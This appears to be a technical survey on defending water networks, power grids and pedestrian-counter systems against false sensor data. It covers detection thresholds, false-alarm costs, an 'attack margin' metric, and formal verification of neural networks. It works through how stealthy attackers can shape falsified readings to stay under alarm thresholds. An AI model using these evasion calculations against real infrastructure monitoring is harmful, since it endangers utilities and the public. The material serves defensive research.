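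SAVIOR changed both the model and the test, so the comparison does not show how much CUSUM contributed. The check used about 5% of the drone's processor time, so computing power is no obstacle. The model left out wind, and gusts caused false alarms in simulation until Quinonez and colleagues added a wind sensor. In a water network, a sudden unmetered demand could also cause false alarms, and a meter on a large customer might prevent them.

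The plant's controller also affects the damage. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues gave an attacker control of an actuator. A controller that responds to accumulated past error brought the frequency back to 60 hertz, while a simpler one left a lasting deviation. When the attacker falsified sensor readings instead, the long-term damage was the same under both controllers. For sensor attacks, *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) bounds the states an attack can reach without triggering a given detector, then chooses the form of the controller that makes this bound smallest. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that every detector design leaves some attacks too faint to detect.

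### Setting the threshold

A common rule is to set the threshold a few standard deviations above the average score. Albustami and Taha, for example, set their CUSUM threshold at the mean residual plus three standard deviations and the allowance at the mean plus half a standard deviation. The resulting false-alarm rate depends on the noise distribution, which is rarely known.

Split conformal calibration avoids assuming a shape. The designer sets aside $n$ attack-free scores that played no part in training the model, sorts them, and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, with

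$$k = \lceil (1 - \alpha)(n + 1) \rceil.$$

For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 1% and 999 scores, $k$ is 990. If the new score comes from the same conditions as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks. Only ten of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This holds however the score is computed, whether from a neural network's reconstruction error or a flow balance.

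A low false-alarm rate requires a lot of clean data. If $k$ is larger than $n$, no threshold among the scores is high enough, so $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$. One false alarm a year on hourly data requires 8,759 clean hours, almost exactly a year. Mu and colleagues took their 97.5% quantiles from 80 event-free runs for nine of their ten checks, but from only 30 for the other, which is fewer than the 39 needed for a conformal guarantee at that level.

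The guarantee assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. Sensor data violate this assumption because neighbouring readings resemble each other and conditions change over the year. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a robotics study, calibrates on the highest score from each complete run instead of on single readings. A plant could do the same with the highest score of each day. With 99 clean days, the threshold would be the highest of the 99 daily maximums, and a false alarm would occur on at most 1% of days, provided the days are exchangeable. The study warns that wear and sensor drift still break the guarantee.

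To cope with the seasons, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues adjust the rate after each reading:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \rho\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is a small step size. Too many alarms therefore raise the threshold. The long-run rate settles at the target, but there is no longer a guarantee for any particular hour. The rule also treats an alarm during a real attack as an error, so a long attack makes the detector less sensitive.

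Calibration uses only normal data, so it cannot show how many attacks a check will detect. It also assumes that those data contain no attacks. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can audit the calibration period but cannot verify that it was free of attacks, and that an intruder who alters the archive undermines the guarantee before the detector starts.

### What false alarms cost

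A false-alarm rate of 1% means about 88 false alarms a year on hourly data, which a small team could investigate, but on one-second data it means the 864 a day mentioned earlier. The usual limit of three standard deviations, which normally distributed noise exceeds 0.27% of the time, still gives about 233 a day on one-second data. Many of these come in bursts because consecutive readings are similar, so an operator may deal with fewer separate incidents.

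False alarms are a worse problem because real attacks are rare. If a utility has one attack and 88 false alarms a year, only about one alarm in 89 is genuine. Operators who learn this from experience may stop checking alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes alert fatigue and loss of trust as operational risks. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the time between false alarms because a percentage doesn't show how often the detector makes a decision. An operator can judge "one false alarm a week" without knowing the sampling rate.

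Another way to reduce the burden is to sort the alarms automatically. Mu and colleagues built HydroJEV to do this. Its ten checks compare, for example, a pump's reported status with its flow, a tank's change in level with its inflow, and several readings with a digital twin (a hydraulic simulation that runs alongside the network). The results go to six hand-written rules and to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed causes in about a second and needs no labelled examples. If Jev and the rules both find a harmless cause (a normal change or a faulty sensor), the system closes the case. All other cases go to a larger language model, which typically takes 30 seconds or more.

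On new simulated events, HydroJEV closed 35 to 38% of the cases, and the overall macro-F1 was no worse than when the larger model reviewed everything. But it had a serious weakness on types of event that Mu and colleagues had not used in the design. It closed 76 of 200 such cases, including 21 attacks and 10 pump failures. The larger model was also poor at these attacks, giving only 20 of the 50 a verdict other than harmless when it worked alone, and 15 when HydroJEV screened the cases first.

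Across all the tests on the main network, Jev identified 34% of concealed attacks and the rules 32%. The supervised classifier described earlier identified 87%, but it depends on labelled attacks. HydroJEV therefore saves reviewers' time but does not limit what a stealthy attacker can do. Mu and colleagues recommend keeping physical interlocks that act regardless of the verdict, such as a float switch that closes the inlet of a full tank.

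Physical rules can also mistake faults for attacks. When Mu and colleagues added three further consistency checks and let them override the other rules, macro-F1 rose to 0.67, but the rules then labelled every case of pump wear as an attack. A worn pump delivers less than its specification, and a falsified reading can make a pump appear to do the same.

### Responding to an alarm

Rejecting a bad reading requires knowing which one is bad. The pipe balance alone cannot identify it, because a residual of 0.2 could come from any of the three meters. If the third meter also appears in a tank balance and both balances fail, it is the most likely source of the error. A plant with few overlapping balances may have to treat a whole group of readings as unreliable.

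A fallback keeps the plant running without the suspect readings. Urbina and colleagues describe one from their earlier work, in which the controller stops using the sensors after an alarm and estimates the plant's state from the commands it has sent. This can only be temporary, because the estimate gets worse without new measurements. They checked that switching to the fallback on a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe, and argue that any automatic response should meet this standard.

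An attacker who wants to trigger the fallback can keep it active by repeatedly sending crude false readings, so a fallback that is safe for only ten minutes is not sufficient unless an operator can take over within that time. For a learned model that only advises operators, the simplest response is to withhold its output and show which physical balance failed.

### Why an independent sensor helps more

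How useful a check is depends on who controls its inputs. In the pipe example, the attacker must lower the learned alarm's score, $q_1 - q_2 - 2.8$, from 1.2 to zero. The table gives the lowest score an attacker can produce without violating the balance.

| Meters the attacker controls | Tolerance of 0.3 | Long attack under CUSUM, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Zero or below | Zero or below |
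| First and second only | 0.9 | 1.1 |

An attacker who controls all three meters only has to make the false readings agree with each other. If the third meter reports through a separate route, the false readings have to agree with the real flow, and the alarm stays on. The equation and the tolerance are the same in both rows.

Redundancy that catches faults may not catch attacks. A second flow meter on the first pipe would expose a drifting instrument, since two meters rarely drift together. But if both report to the same controller, an intruder there can change both readings. Albustami and Taha found a similar weakness where a single pipe feeds a metered customer, because an attacker can satisfy the balance there by falsifying just two readings.

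A digital twin can also depend on compromised readings. Mu and colleagues set their twin's tank levels to the reported ones 11 hours before the end of each six-hour case, then replay the reported pump states. All their attacks began after that reset. An attack as long as the 60-hour one in BATADAL would eventually give the twin a false starting level, and the difference between the twin and the readings would shrink. If a check pauses while a valve is switching and takes the valve's state from the same controller, an intruder could keep it paused by reporting constant switching. Limiting how long a check may pause would reduce this risk.

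In recordings from a large US water utility with more than 100 controllers, Urbina and colleagues found that a model that predicted one signal with the help of a closely correlated one restricted a stealthy attacker more than a model of the signal alone. They assumed that the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator, however, can keep all residuals at zero while driving the plant into any state. Quinonez and colleagues exclude this case and require at least one combination of sensor and actuator that reveals the attack.

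Many plants lack the meters needed to check physical consistency. Nijsse and colleagues cite an audit of SWaT in which checks based on relations learned from data detected only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. The other attacks affected stages without the necessary meters or stayed within normal noise. A new sensor is therefore most useful where it lets operators check a balance they could not check before, and where its readings reach the check without passing through the controller they are meant to verify.

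## Measuring how much a constraint improves robustness

New sensors and balance checks cost money, so a utility needs to know how much protection they would add. Attacking the finished system shows how robust it is, but not how much of that robustness comes from the constraint. To measure that, a tester has to attack the system both with the constraint and without it.

### The attack margin

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues, who study street counters, propose a single number for this comparison. Let $I^*(\kappa, \lambda)$ be the worst damage a stealthy attacker can do by falsifying $\kappa$ sensors when the constraint has weight $\lambda$. The attack margin is

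$$M(\kappa) = 1 - \frac{I^*(\kappa, \lambda)}{I^*(\kappa, 0)}.$$

A margin of 0 means the constraint made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the worst damage. For a fair comparison, the two versions should differ only in the constraint and raise false alarms at the same rate. The attacker must also optimise the falsified readings separately for each version, because reusing those computed against the unconstrained version would make the constraint look more effective than it is.

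The three pipe meters from earlier read $(10, 6, 4)$. The balance $q_1 = q_2 + q_3$ has a tolerance of 0.3, and the alarm score is $q_1 - q_2 - 2.8$. The damage is the amount by which the attacker lowers the score. Suppose a range check already keeps each false reading within 0.9 of the true one.

| Meters the attacker controls | Worst damage without the balance | Worst damage with it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
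| First and second | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| All three | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.33 |

An attacker who controls all three meters can lower the first by 0.6, raise the second by 0.6 and lower the third by 0.9, which leaves an imbalance of exactly 0.3. The margin is therefore hard to interpret without the access budget.

Recalibration also affects the margin, because a balance check adds false alarms of its own. If the range check has to widen from 0.9 to 1.0 to compensate, the worst damage with all three meters rises to 1.3 and the margin falls to 0.28. If the alarm compares the two outflows instead, the balance check does not restrict the attacker at all, and the wider range check raises the worst damage from 1.8 to 2.0, which makes the margin negative.

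If models with and without a physical constraint are compared at different alarm thresholds, the effect of the threshold can easily be mistaken for a benefit of the constraint. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) derives a limit on how far a stealthy attacker can shift a state estimate, and lowering the alarm threshold reduces this limit proportionally. In many of the paper's 1,000 randomly generated systems, the threshold could be set a quarter below the level that rules out false alarms without causing many false alarms.

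Control engineers have long judged defences by the worst damage an attacker can do without being detected. For linear systems with random noise, *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) proves that one measure of this damage can be computed exactly by solving a set of convex problems. The margin would then be exact too. There is generally no comparable method for neural networks.

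### Why one attack gives only an estimate

A tester who has to search for the worst falsification gets only a lower bound on the damage it can do. The margin is calculated from the ratio of two such bounds, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose the search finds damage of 9.4% without the constraint and 4.3% with it, which gives a margin of 0.54. The true margin would be 0.20 if the worst cases were 10% and 8%, and 0.70 if they were 15% and 4.5%.

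The damage estimate by Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues is a lower bound. They call it conservative, but for a defender it is optimistic, because the actual damage could be greater. They also expect a stronger attack to lower the margin. This is likely, though not certain, because a constraint usually makes the attack's search harder.

The pipe example shows how a weak search can inflate the margin. Following the gradient changes the readings by $(-0.9, +0.9, 0)$, which leaves an imbalance of 1.8. If the search then shrinks the whole change until it passes the balance check, only a sixth of it remains. The damage is 0.3 and the apparent margin is 0.83. The true margin is 0.33, because the attacker controls all three meters and this search never changes the third.

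The attack on the street counters includes a step of this kind, which scales down all the false counts for an hour whenever that hour's alarm score exceeds the threshold. An attacker with one counter chooses only one number an hour, so scaling probably weakens the attack little. An attacker with twenty could instead offset one false count with another, so the measured margin could be well above the true one. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues also describe a version that uses a penalty instead of scaling, but they acknowledge that all their margins at different access budgets come from one specific attacker. Their 280 attacks took 56 hours at 12 minutes each, which suggests that they ran each attack only once, without restarts from other starting points.

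### Pedestrian counters in Melbourne

Their study, published in September 2026, uses hourly counts from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne between 2019 and 2024. The street network has 4,013 junctions and 9,842 one-way segments, and the counters cover 1.18% of the segments. A neural network estimates the flow on every segment and predicts the next counts. When the real counts arrive, it corrects its estimates for the segments with counters and for those up to four steps away. The constraint is flow conservation at the junctions, with the bounded allowance for shops and stations described earlier.

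The attacker knows the network's parameters and the alarm threshold, and can make the compromised counters report any plausible whole number. The attacker tries to change the estimated flows as much as possible without triggering an alarm. Damage is the total change across all segments, as a share of the total estimated flow. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues drew 20 sets of compromised counters for each access budget.

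| Counters compromised | Damage without the constraint | Damage with it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.7%) | 9.4% | 4.3% | 0.54 |
| 20 (34.5%) | 62.8% | About 51% | 0.19 |

The margin falls as the attacker compromises more counters, but the absolute reduction in damage grows from about 5 percentage points to 12. Even so, the operator's flow estimates are still half wrong. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the falling margin to the attacker's growing ability to invent a flow pattern that nearly balances. They also calculated the share of independent directions of falsification that the conservation law can remove. This share is about 41% with either one or twenty compromised counters, so it does not predict the damage, which depends on how useful the remaining directions are to the attacker.

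With so few segments metered, the counts alone can rarely violate conservation, because missing pedestrians could have turned into an unmetered street. The conservation residual is therefore computed from the network's estimated flows, and it is large when a false count makes those estimates unbalanced. The margin thus depends on how this particular network spreads its corrections as well as on the conservation law.

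The damage figures also measure how far the attack moves the network's own estimates, not how far those estimates are from the true flows. Most of the estimates cannot be checked against a counter. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested the network by hiding ten counters from it and reconstructing their flows from the others. The average error was 23% lower than with a standard interpolation method, but this advantage disappeared at locations more than four steps from a counter.

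An attack on the counters would not affect a network that ignored them, so a margin has to be read together with accuracy. Correcting the estimates with each new count reduced the mean absolute error from 58.4 to 54.1 pedestrians an hour. Adding the constraint raised the error to 54.9. This increase is only 1.5%, but it cancels almost a fifth of the improvement from the corrections. Some of the protection may therefore come from the network reacting less to its counters.

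### Where the protection comes from

The Melbourne system uses the constraint twice, as a penalty in training and as a term in the alarm score. With five compromised counters, the margin was 0.39 when the system used both, 0.15 with the training penalty alone, and 0.21 with the alarm-score term alone.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the constraint is needed both in training and in checking. They argue that a network not trained to conserve flow has a large, noisy residual even in normal operation, which hides the effect of an attack, while training alone produces a balance that is never checked. Their results support the milder conclusion that each half is useful alone and that the combination does somewhat better than two independent defences would. Defences that independently removed 15% and 21% of the damage would together have a margin of $1 - 0.85 \times 0.79 = 0.33$.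 In a water plant with a meter on every pipe at a junction, the residual can be computed directly from the readings, so a check there would depend less on how the model was trained.

A control experiment replaced the street graph with one that links each location to its nearest neighbours by distance. A "conservation" residual can still be computed on this graph, but pedestrians do not move along its links. The margin fell from 0.39 to 0.09, while the system detected simple attacks, such as replayed or rescaled counts, almost as well as before. This is the study's best evidence that the physical law matters, because the control keeps the general design and the penalty but removes the physical meaning. Tests with only simple attacks could not have distinguished the two systems.

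The margin peaked at a constraint weight of 10 and then fell as the weight increased. The error of the probabilistic forecasts, measured by a standard score, rose from 39.8 without the constraint to 41.6 at a weight of 10 and 63.5 at a weight of 1,000, where balancing the flows made the network match the counts less closely. Choosing the weight with the highest margin favours a setting where this particular attack does badly, so the chosen weight should also be tested with a different attack.

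### Failures and detection delays

The Melbourne researchers report several failures. An attacker who controls a third of the counters is barely restricted. They describe a bias that builds up over 30 days as "effectively invisible" within a week, both to their detector and to every other one they tested. All the detectors also failed at first on data from the pandemic, which the researchers had held back as a separate test. Even with a threshold that adapts to recent scores, their detector raised false alarms in 42% of hours in the first month, and it took 19 days to recover. The study covers one city at hourly resolution, and its allowance for people entering and leaving buildings is learned rather than measured.

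The reported detection delays need to be compared with the delays that false alarms alone would produce. The researchers set all detectors to raise false alarms in 1.1% of hours. If these alarms were independent, a detector that could not detect the attack would raise one within 63 hours half the time. The constrained detector's median delay against the optimised attack on five counters was 64 hours, which is weak evidence that it detected anything. Real false alarms tend to come in bursts, which makes the typical wait for one longer and the result slightly more favourable to the detector. A fully stealthy attack would never raise an alarm, so some of these attacks must have crossed the detection threshold, which moves over time.

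The result is more convincing for coordinated attacks, which imitate a consistent flow pattern but are not optimised against the detector. The constraint reduced the median delay from 95 hours to 31, and a chance alarm would come that early only 29% of the time.

An attack that sometimes crosses the alarm threshold may do more harm than one that never does. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks from hidden attacks, which raise alarms at the normal false-alarm rate. In Melbourne, a hidden attacker could exceed the threshold for almost two hours a week without changing the number of alarms. The study did not test how the constraint performs against such an attacker.

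### Why point-adjusted F1 hides the difference

Many studies of anomaly detectors report a point-adjusted F1 score, which counts every record of an attack as detected if the detector flags even one of them. For the optimised attack on five Melbourne counters, the table compares this score with affiliation F1, which depends on how close in time the alarms are to the attacks. CATCH is the strongest published detector in the comparison.

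| Detector | Affiliation F1 | Point-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| CATCH | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Melbourne network without the constraint | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Melbourne network with the constraint | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The constraint doubles the affiliation score but raises the point-adjusted score by only 0.01.

Point adjustment can give a high F1 score to a detector that raises alarms at random. Suppose such a detector flags 1.1% of hours in a year with ten week-long attacks. It has an 84% chance of flagging at least one of the 168 hours in any given attack, and point adjustment then counts the whole week as detected. On average, the detector is credited with more than 1,400 attack hours and raises only about 78 false alarms. Its point-adjusted F1 is therefore about 0.89, while its ordinary F1 is about 0.02. Longer attacks inflate the adjusted score further, because a random alarm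 is more likely to fall within each one.

The Melbourne scores are also hard to reconcile with the delays reported beside them. In the median run, CUSUM, CATCH and the unconstrained network failed to detect the optimised attack within a week. If a detector misses half of a set of equally long attacks, its point-adjusted F1 cannot exceed 0.67. The scores above 0.67 must therefore come from longer attacks or a different threshold.

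### Security assessment in power grids

Power-grid researchers have made a related comparison for classifiers that predict whether a grid will stay secure, for example after losing a line. They usually keep the model fixed and measure how much harder it is to fool when the false inputs must obey physical constraints. The difference is the benefit of a perfect run-time check that rejects every input that violates the constraints.

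*Data security of machine learning applied in low-carbon smart grid* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets up this problem for tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees. The attacker must satisfy physical limits and the power balance, and evade bad-data detection. *CoRE* (Zhang and Yau, 2023) combines similar requirements with a limit on how much data the attacker can corrupt.

The clearest figures come from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Constrained Robustness Enhancement for Tree Ensembles Applied in Smart Grid*. They applied 12,000 load patterns, sampled from New York State data, to the IEEE 14-bus grid and trained a random forest to predict whether the grid would remain stable without one of its lines. They then used an optimisation solver to search for the smallest input change that would alter each prediction. For a tree ensemble, a solver that runs to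 completion either finds this change or proves that none exists, so the result does not depend on a gradient search. The table shows results for the forest with ordinary training.

| Constraints on the false inputs | Average smallest change (relative) | Inputs that no allowed change can misclassify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0019 | 0% |
| Inequalities | 0.0106 | 61.5% |
| Inequalities and equalities | 0.0170 | 98.7% |

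In the study's results, the constraints make almost every input safe, but one of the inequalities limits how far each false load can be from the true one. This limit is an assumption about the attacker, not a law of physics, and tightening it would automatically make more inputs safe. The equalities also have no tolerance, although real meter readings never balance exactly. Since the study did not test the equalities alone, it does not show how much of the protection comes from the power balance.

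Yang and colleagues' headline claim is that their training method increased robustness by 100%. With all constraints in place, the method raised the average smallest change needed to cause a misclassification from 0.0170 to 0.0341. But the share of inputs that cannot be misclassified rose only from 98.7% to 99.2%. The average is meaningful only for inputs that can be misclassified, so the doubling probably applies to about 1% of inputs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the share of inputs that cannot be misclassified depends mainly on the problem and not much on the training.

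The grid study also compared two kinds of adversarial training, which the studies of water plants and bridges did not. Adding physically possible adversarial examples raised the average smallest change needed to fool the model by 40%, while adding unconstrained ones raised it by 6%. This is some evidence that constraints help in training, though it comes from one small simulated grid. The results for a second model, XGBoost, add little because eight of its nine figures under all constraints match the random forest's to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

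Evidence from neural networks is more mixed. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used formal verification, which proves what a network can do across a whole range of inputs. In this study, which Zhang and colleagues reviewed, limits on generation and load made the power balance redundant. The benefit of a constraint therefore depends on which other checks the system already has. A utility should compare its full system with and without the new constraint, rather than adding up margins from separate tests.

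These studies count wrong classifications, whereas the attack margin measures damage, and the two can differ considerably. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* points out that an attacker who alters a false-data injection to fool a detector must also preserve the injection's physical effect. An alteration that hides the injection by mostly undoing it would count as a successful attack in a classification test but do little damage.

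The number of sensors an attacker controls can matter as much as constraints. Song, Tan and colleagues, in *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, attacked a neural network that reads one second of voltages from the 39 buses of a simulated New England grid. Random errors of up to 20% of the nominal voltage hardly affected it. A one-step gradient attack within the same limit reduced its accuracy to 84.2% when the attacker controlled 15 buses and to 45.5% with 20. They conclude that an attacker needs about half the buses. But they always attacked the first buses on the list, so an attacker who chose the most useful ones might need fewer. They did not require the false voltages to be consistent with each other, so the study measures only the effect of how many buses the attacker controls.

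### Where the comparison is missing

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues found no earlier study that measured, from the defender's side, how much a conservation law restricts an attacker. None of the studies described earlier, which cover water networks, learned state estimators, bridges and nuclear models, makes the full comparison. For example, the 118-bus study by Falas and colleagues includes no neural network without physics. No such comparison appears to exist for pipelines either.

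A water plant would be a good first test case because recordings exist, many of the balances are linear, and the Melbourne attacks needed only one consumer graphics card. The test should compromise sensors that share a controller rather than random sets, because they often appear together in a balance. In the pipe example, a third meter on the same controller reduces the margin from 0.83 to 0.33. An operator could use a separate margin for each controller to see which meters are worth moving to an independent connection.

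## Proving limits on what an attack can do

Unlike a failed attack search, formal verification can show that a model is robust, by proving that no input in a stated region changes the model's answer.

Let $X$ be the set of readings an attacker could present, and let the alarm stay on while the score $f(x)$ is positive. The worst case is

$$m^* = \min_{x \in X} f(x).$$

An attack search can only find scores at or above $m^*$, while a verifier computes a certified bound at or below it. If the bound is positive, no attacker limited to $X$ can silence the alarm. A negative bound is inconclusive until the verifier tightens it or finds a working attack. Certified bounds on the damage with and without a constraint would give a proved range for the attack margin instead of an estimate.

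### Two ways to verify a network

Researchers developed most verification methods for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, then outputs $h = \max(0, z)$. It is "on" when $z$ is positive and "off" otherwise. If we knew which units were on, we could find the lowest score by solving a linear program, which a computer can do quickly.

Mixed-integer programming searches over the on/off patterns. Suppose $z$ must lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and let $b$ be 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

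$$h \geq 0, \quad h \geq z, \quad h \leq u b, \quad h \leq z - l(1-b).$$

The constraints force $h = z$ when $b = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $b = 0$. A solver that runs to completion returns the true worst case and the readings that produce it. But $n$ undecided units have up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, so the running time can grow exponentially with $n$.

Bound propagation avoids this search by calculating a range for each unit, layer by layer. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, ignores the relations between quantities. If $z$ lies between −0.2 and 2.6, then $h$ lies between 0 and 2.6, and interval arithmetic puts $h - z$ between −2.6 and 2.8, although its true range is 0 to 0.2.

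CROWN, a more precise method, encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \leq h \leq \frac{u}{u-l}(z-l), \quad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

The final bound is then a linear function of the readings, which is easy to minimise when each reading has its own range. With $\alpha = 1$, these lines give the correct range for $h - z$, but in a large network the gaps between the lines add up. Later versions tighten the bounds by optimising $\alpha$ and by splitting undecided units into "on" and "off" cases, as Su and Zhao (2024) explain in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*. With enough splitting, the result is as conclusive as mixed-integer programming, but the number of cases can again grow exponentially.

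### A constraint that completes a proof

Take the three pipe meters again, with true readings of $(10, 6, 4)$. A network with one ReLU computes

$$h = \max(0,\; q_1 - q_2 - 2.8)$$

and raises an alarm when $h$ is above 0.1. The attacker can change each reading by up to 0.7.

Without the balance constraint, the input to the unit can be as low as $9.3 - 6.7 - 2.8 = -0.2$, so the unit could be off and the verifier cannot prove that the alarm stays on. The readings $(9.3, 6.7, 4)$ do silence the alarm, but they leave an imbalance of 1.4.

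Now add the balance with its tolerance of 0.3, so that $q_1 - q_2 \geq q_3 - 0.3$. Since $q_3$ is at least 3.3,

$$q_1 - q_2 - 2.8 \;\geq\; 3.3 - 0.3 - 2.8 \;=\; 0.2.$$

The alarm stays on because the unit is always on and $h$ is at least 0.2. This proof holds for any tolerance below 0.4.

In mixed-integer programming, the balance is just two more inequalities. Bound propagation needs an extra step, which Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, provide. Suppose each reading $x_j$ lies within $\epsilon_j$ of a central value $\hat{x}_j$, and a constraint requires $g \cdot x + k \leq 0$. The minimum of $a \cdot x + c$ is then

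$$\max_{\beta \geq 0} \; (a + \beta g) \cdot \hat{x} - \sum_j |a_j + \beta g_j| \, \epsilon_j + c + \beta k.$$

For any allowed readings, $g \cdot x + k$ is zero or negative, so adding $\beta$ times this quantity never raises the function. Every $\beta$ therefore gives a valid lower bound, and the best $\beta$ gives the exact minimum. In the example, $a = (1, -1, 0)$, $c = -2.8$, $g = (-1, 1, 1)$ and $k = -0.3$. The bound equals $-0.2 + 0.4\beta$ up to $\beta = 1$ and $2.6 - 2.4\beta$ for larger $\beta$. Its maximum, at $\beta = 1$, is 0.2, as before. Setting $\beta = 0$ ignores the balance and gives $-0.2$.

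Zhou and colleagues also offer a method that needs less computation and uses the constraint only to narrow the range of each reading. It would not help here, because every reading can still reach both ends of its range in some balanced combination. For example, $q_1$ can be 9.3 if the other two are 5.3 and 4.0. A designer should therefore check how a verifier uses a constraint, as well as whether it accepts one. Zhou and colleagues take their constraints mainly from the verifier's intermediate results, although they note that their method can use constraints from other sources.

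### Safe regions for power-grid classifiers

As far as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis know, their paper *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* was the first to prove such properties for neural networks in power systems. They used mixed-integer programming to study networks that classify a grid's operating point as safe or unsafe. A point is safe if the grid stays within its limits even after losing any one of a set of lines.

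The smallest grid Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis studied has nine buses. The neural network's four inputs are the outputs of two generators and a wind farm, and one variable load, each scaled to between 0 and 1. A third generator makes up the difference between supply and demand, so the power balance and this generator's limits put a linear constraint on the inputs. They calculated how far the inputs could move from a reference point before the neural network's answer changed, with and without this constraint.

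Around full generation and load, where the grid is unsafe, the constraint clearly enlarged the region that the network provably classifies as unsafe, bringing it closer to its true extent of 53.7% of each input's range. Around zero generation and load, where the grid is safe, the constraint made no difference. A constraint enlarges the proven region only if it rules out all of the nearest inputs that change the classification, so at least one of those inputs must already have satisfied it in the safe case.

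The constraint also removed some physically impossible results. Without it, the highest wind output that the networks classified as safe was 97 to 99% of capacity, compared with a true limit of 92.5%. The solver had set all other generation and the load to zero, and the third generator could not have absorbed so much wind power. With the constraint, the figure fell to 89 to 90%.

On a 162-bus grid with 17 inputs, the constraint extended the proved unsafe region around zero generation from 59.4% to 65.2%, close to the true 66.2%. The researchers could prove this only after setting 80% of the network's weights to zero. With all the weights in place, the solver had found no answer after 50 minutes.

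A proof that the network's classification stays the same does not show that the classification is correct. Near zero load on the nine-bus grid, the region that the sparser network was proven to classify as safe extended slightly beyond the region that was actually safe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis compared changed classifications with a conventional grid calculation to distinguish errors from correct changes.

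### Larger networks and AC equations

These physical constraints were linear because they came from the simplified "DC" model. The full AC equations multiply voltages together, which makes exact verification much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier study that could not determine the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

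*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies bound propagation to networks that predict the cheapest safe way to meet a given set of loads, on grids of up to 793 buses. One design predicts the voltage at every bus, then uses the AC equations to calculate the line flows and the power each generator must produce. The networks are small, with three hidden layers of up to 250 units.

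The table compares the certified bound with the worst violation of a generator's power limit in 5,000 test cases. Values are in "per unit", which means multiples of a grid's reference power. Bound-aware training adds a penalty on the bounds that CROWN computes.

| Grid | Ordinary training: worst in tests / certified bound | Bound-aware training: worst in tests / certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 / 68.89 | 0.30 / 0.73 |
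| 118 buses | 1.21 / 70.98 | 1.48 / 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 / 171.85 | 3.70 / 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 / 3,820 | 0.76 / 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the two numbers in each pair. For the 118-bus grid, this range was too wide to be useful after ordinary training, but narrow enough to be quite informative after bound-aware training. The worst violations found in the tests hardly improved, and some got slightly worse, so the training may have done more to make the networks easier to verify than to improve their behaviour. Giraud and colleagues attribute the largest bounds to loose relaxations and limited computing time.

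Giraud and colleagues apply physical equations to the network's outputs. Its inputs are loads that can each vary independently between 60% and 100% of nominal. A learned state estimator takes voltages and power flows as inputs, so verifying it against physically consistent false readings would require using the AC equations to limit the input region. That region would then have curved boundaries. They did not attempt this.

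In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied networks with up to 9.6 million parameters that decide which power lines to switch off to prevent wildfires. They searched for inputs that would force the operator to disconnect the most customers, even after the best possible adjustment of the generators. The search always found worse cases than random sampling. However, its "guaranteed" bound is a lower bound on the damage, so it does not rule out worse cases or prove a limit for networks of this size.

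General-purpose verifiers have improved considerably. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. The 2026 version of the competition's standard format is the first that can express linear constraints such as a flow balance, which removes a practical obstacle to verifying a water-plant detector together with the plant's balances. The competition's AC power problems, like the work of Giraud and colleagues, apply the physics to the outputs. Their proposers acknowledge that the load perturbations do not exactly match physical laws.

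### Randomised smoothing

Some models are too large or complicated to verify directly. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any classifier by changing how the system uses it. The system makes many copies of the readings, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. In the two-class case, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the common answer has probability $p$, no change shorter than

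$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length means straight-line distance. The guarantee works because a small shift in the readings can change the probability of any answer only by a limited amount. It applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier.

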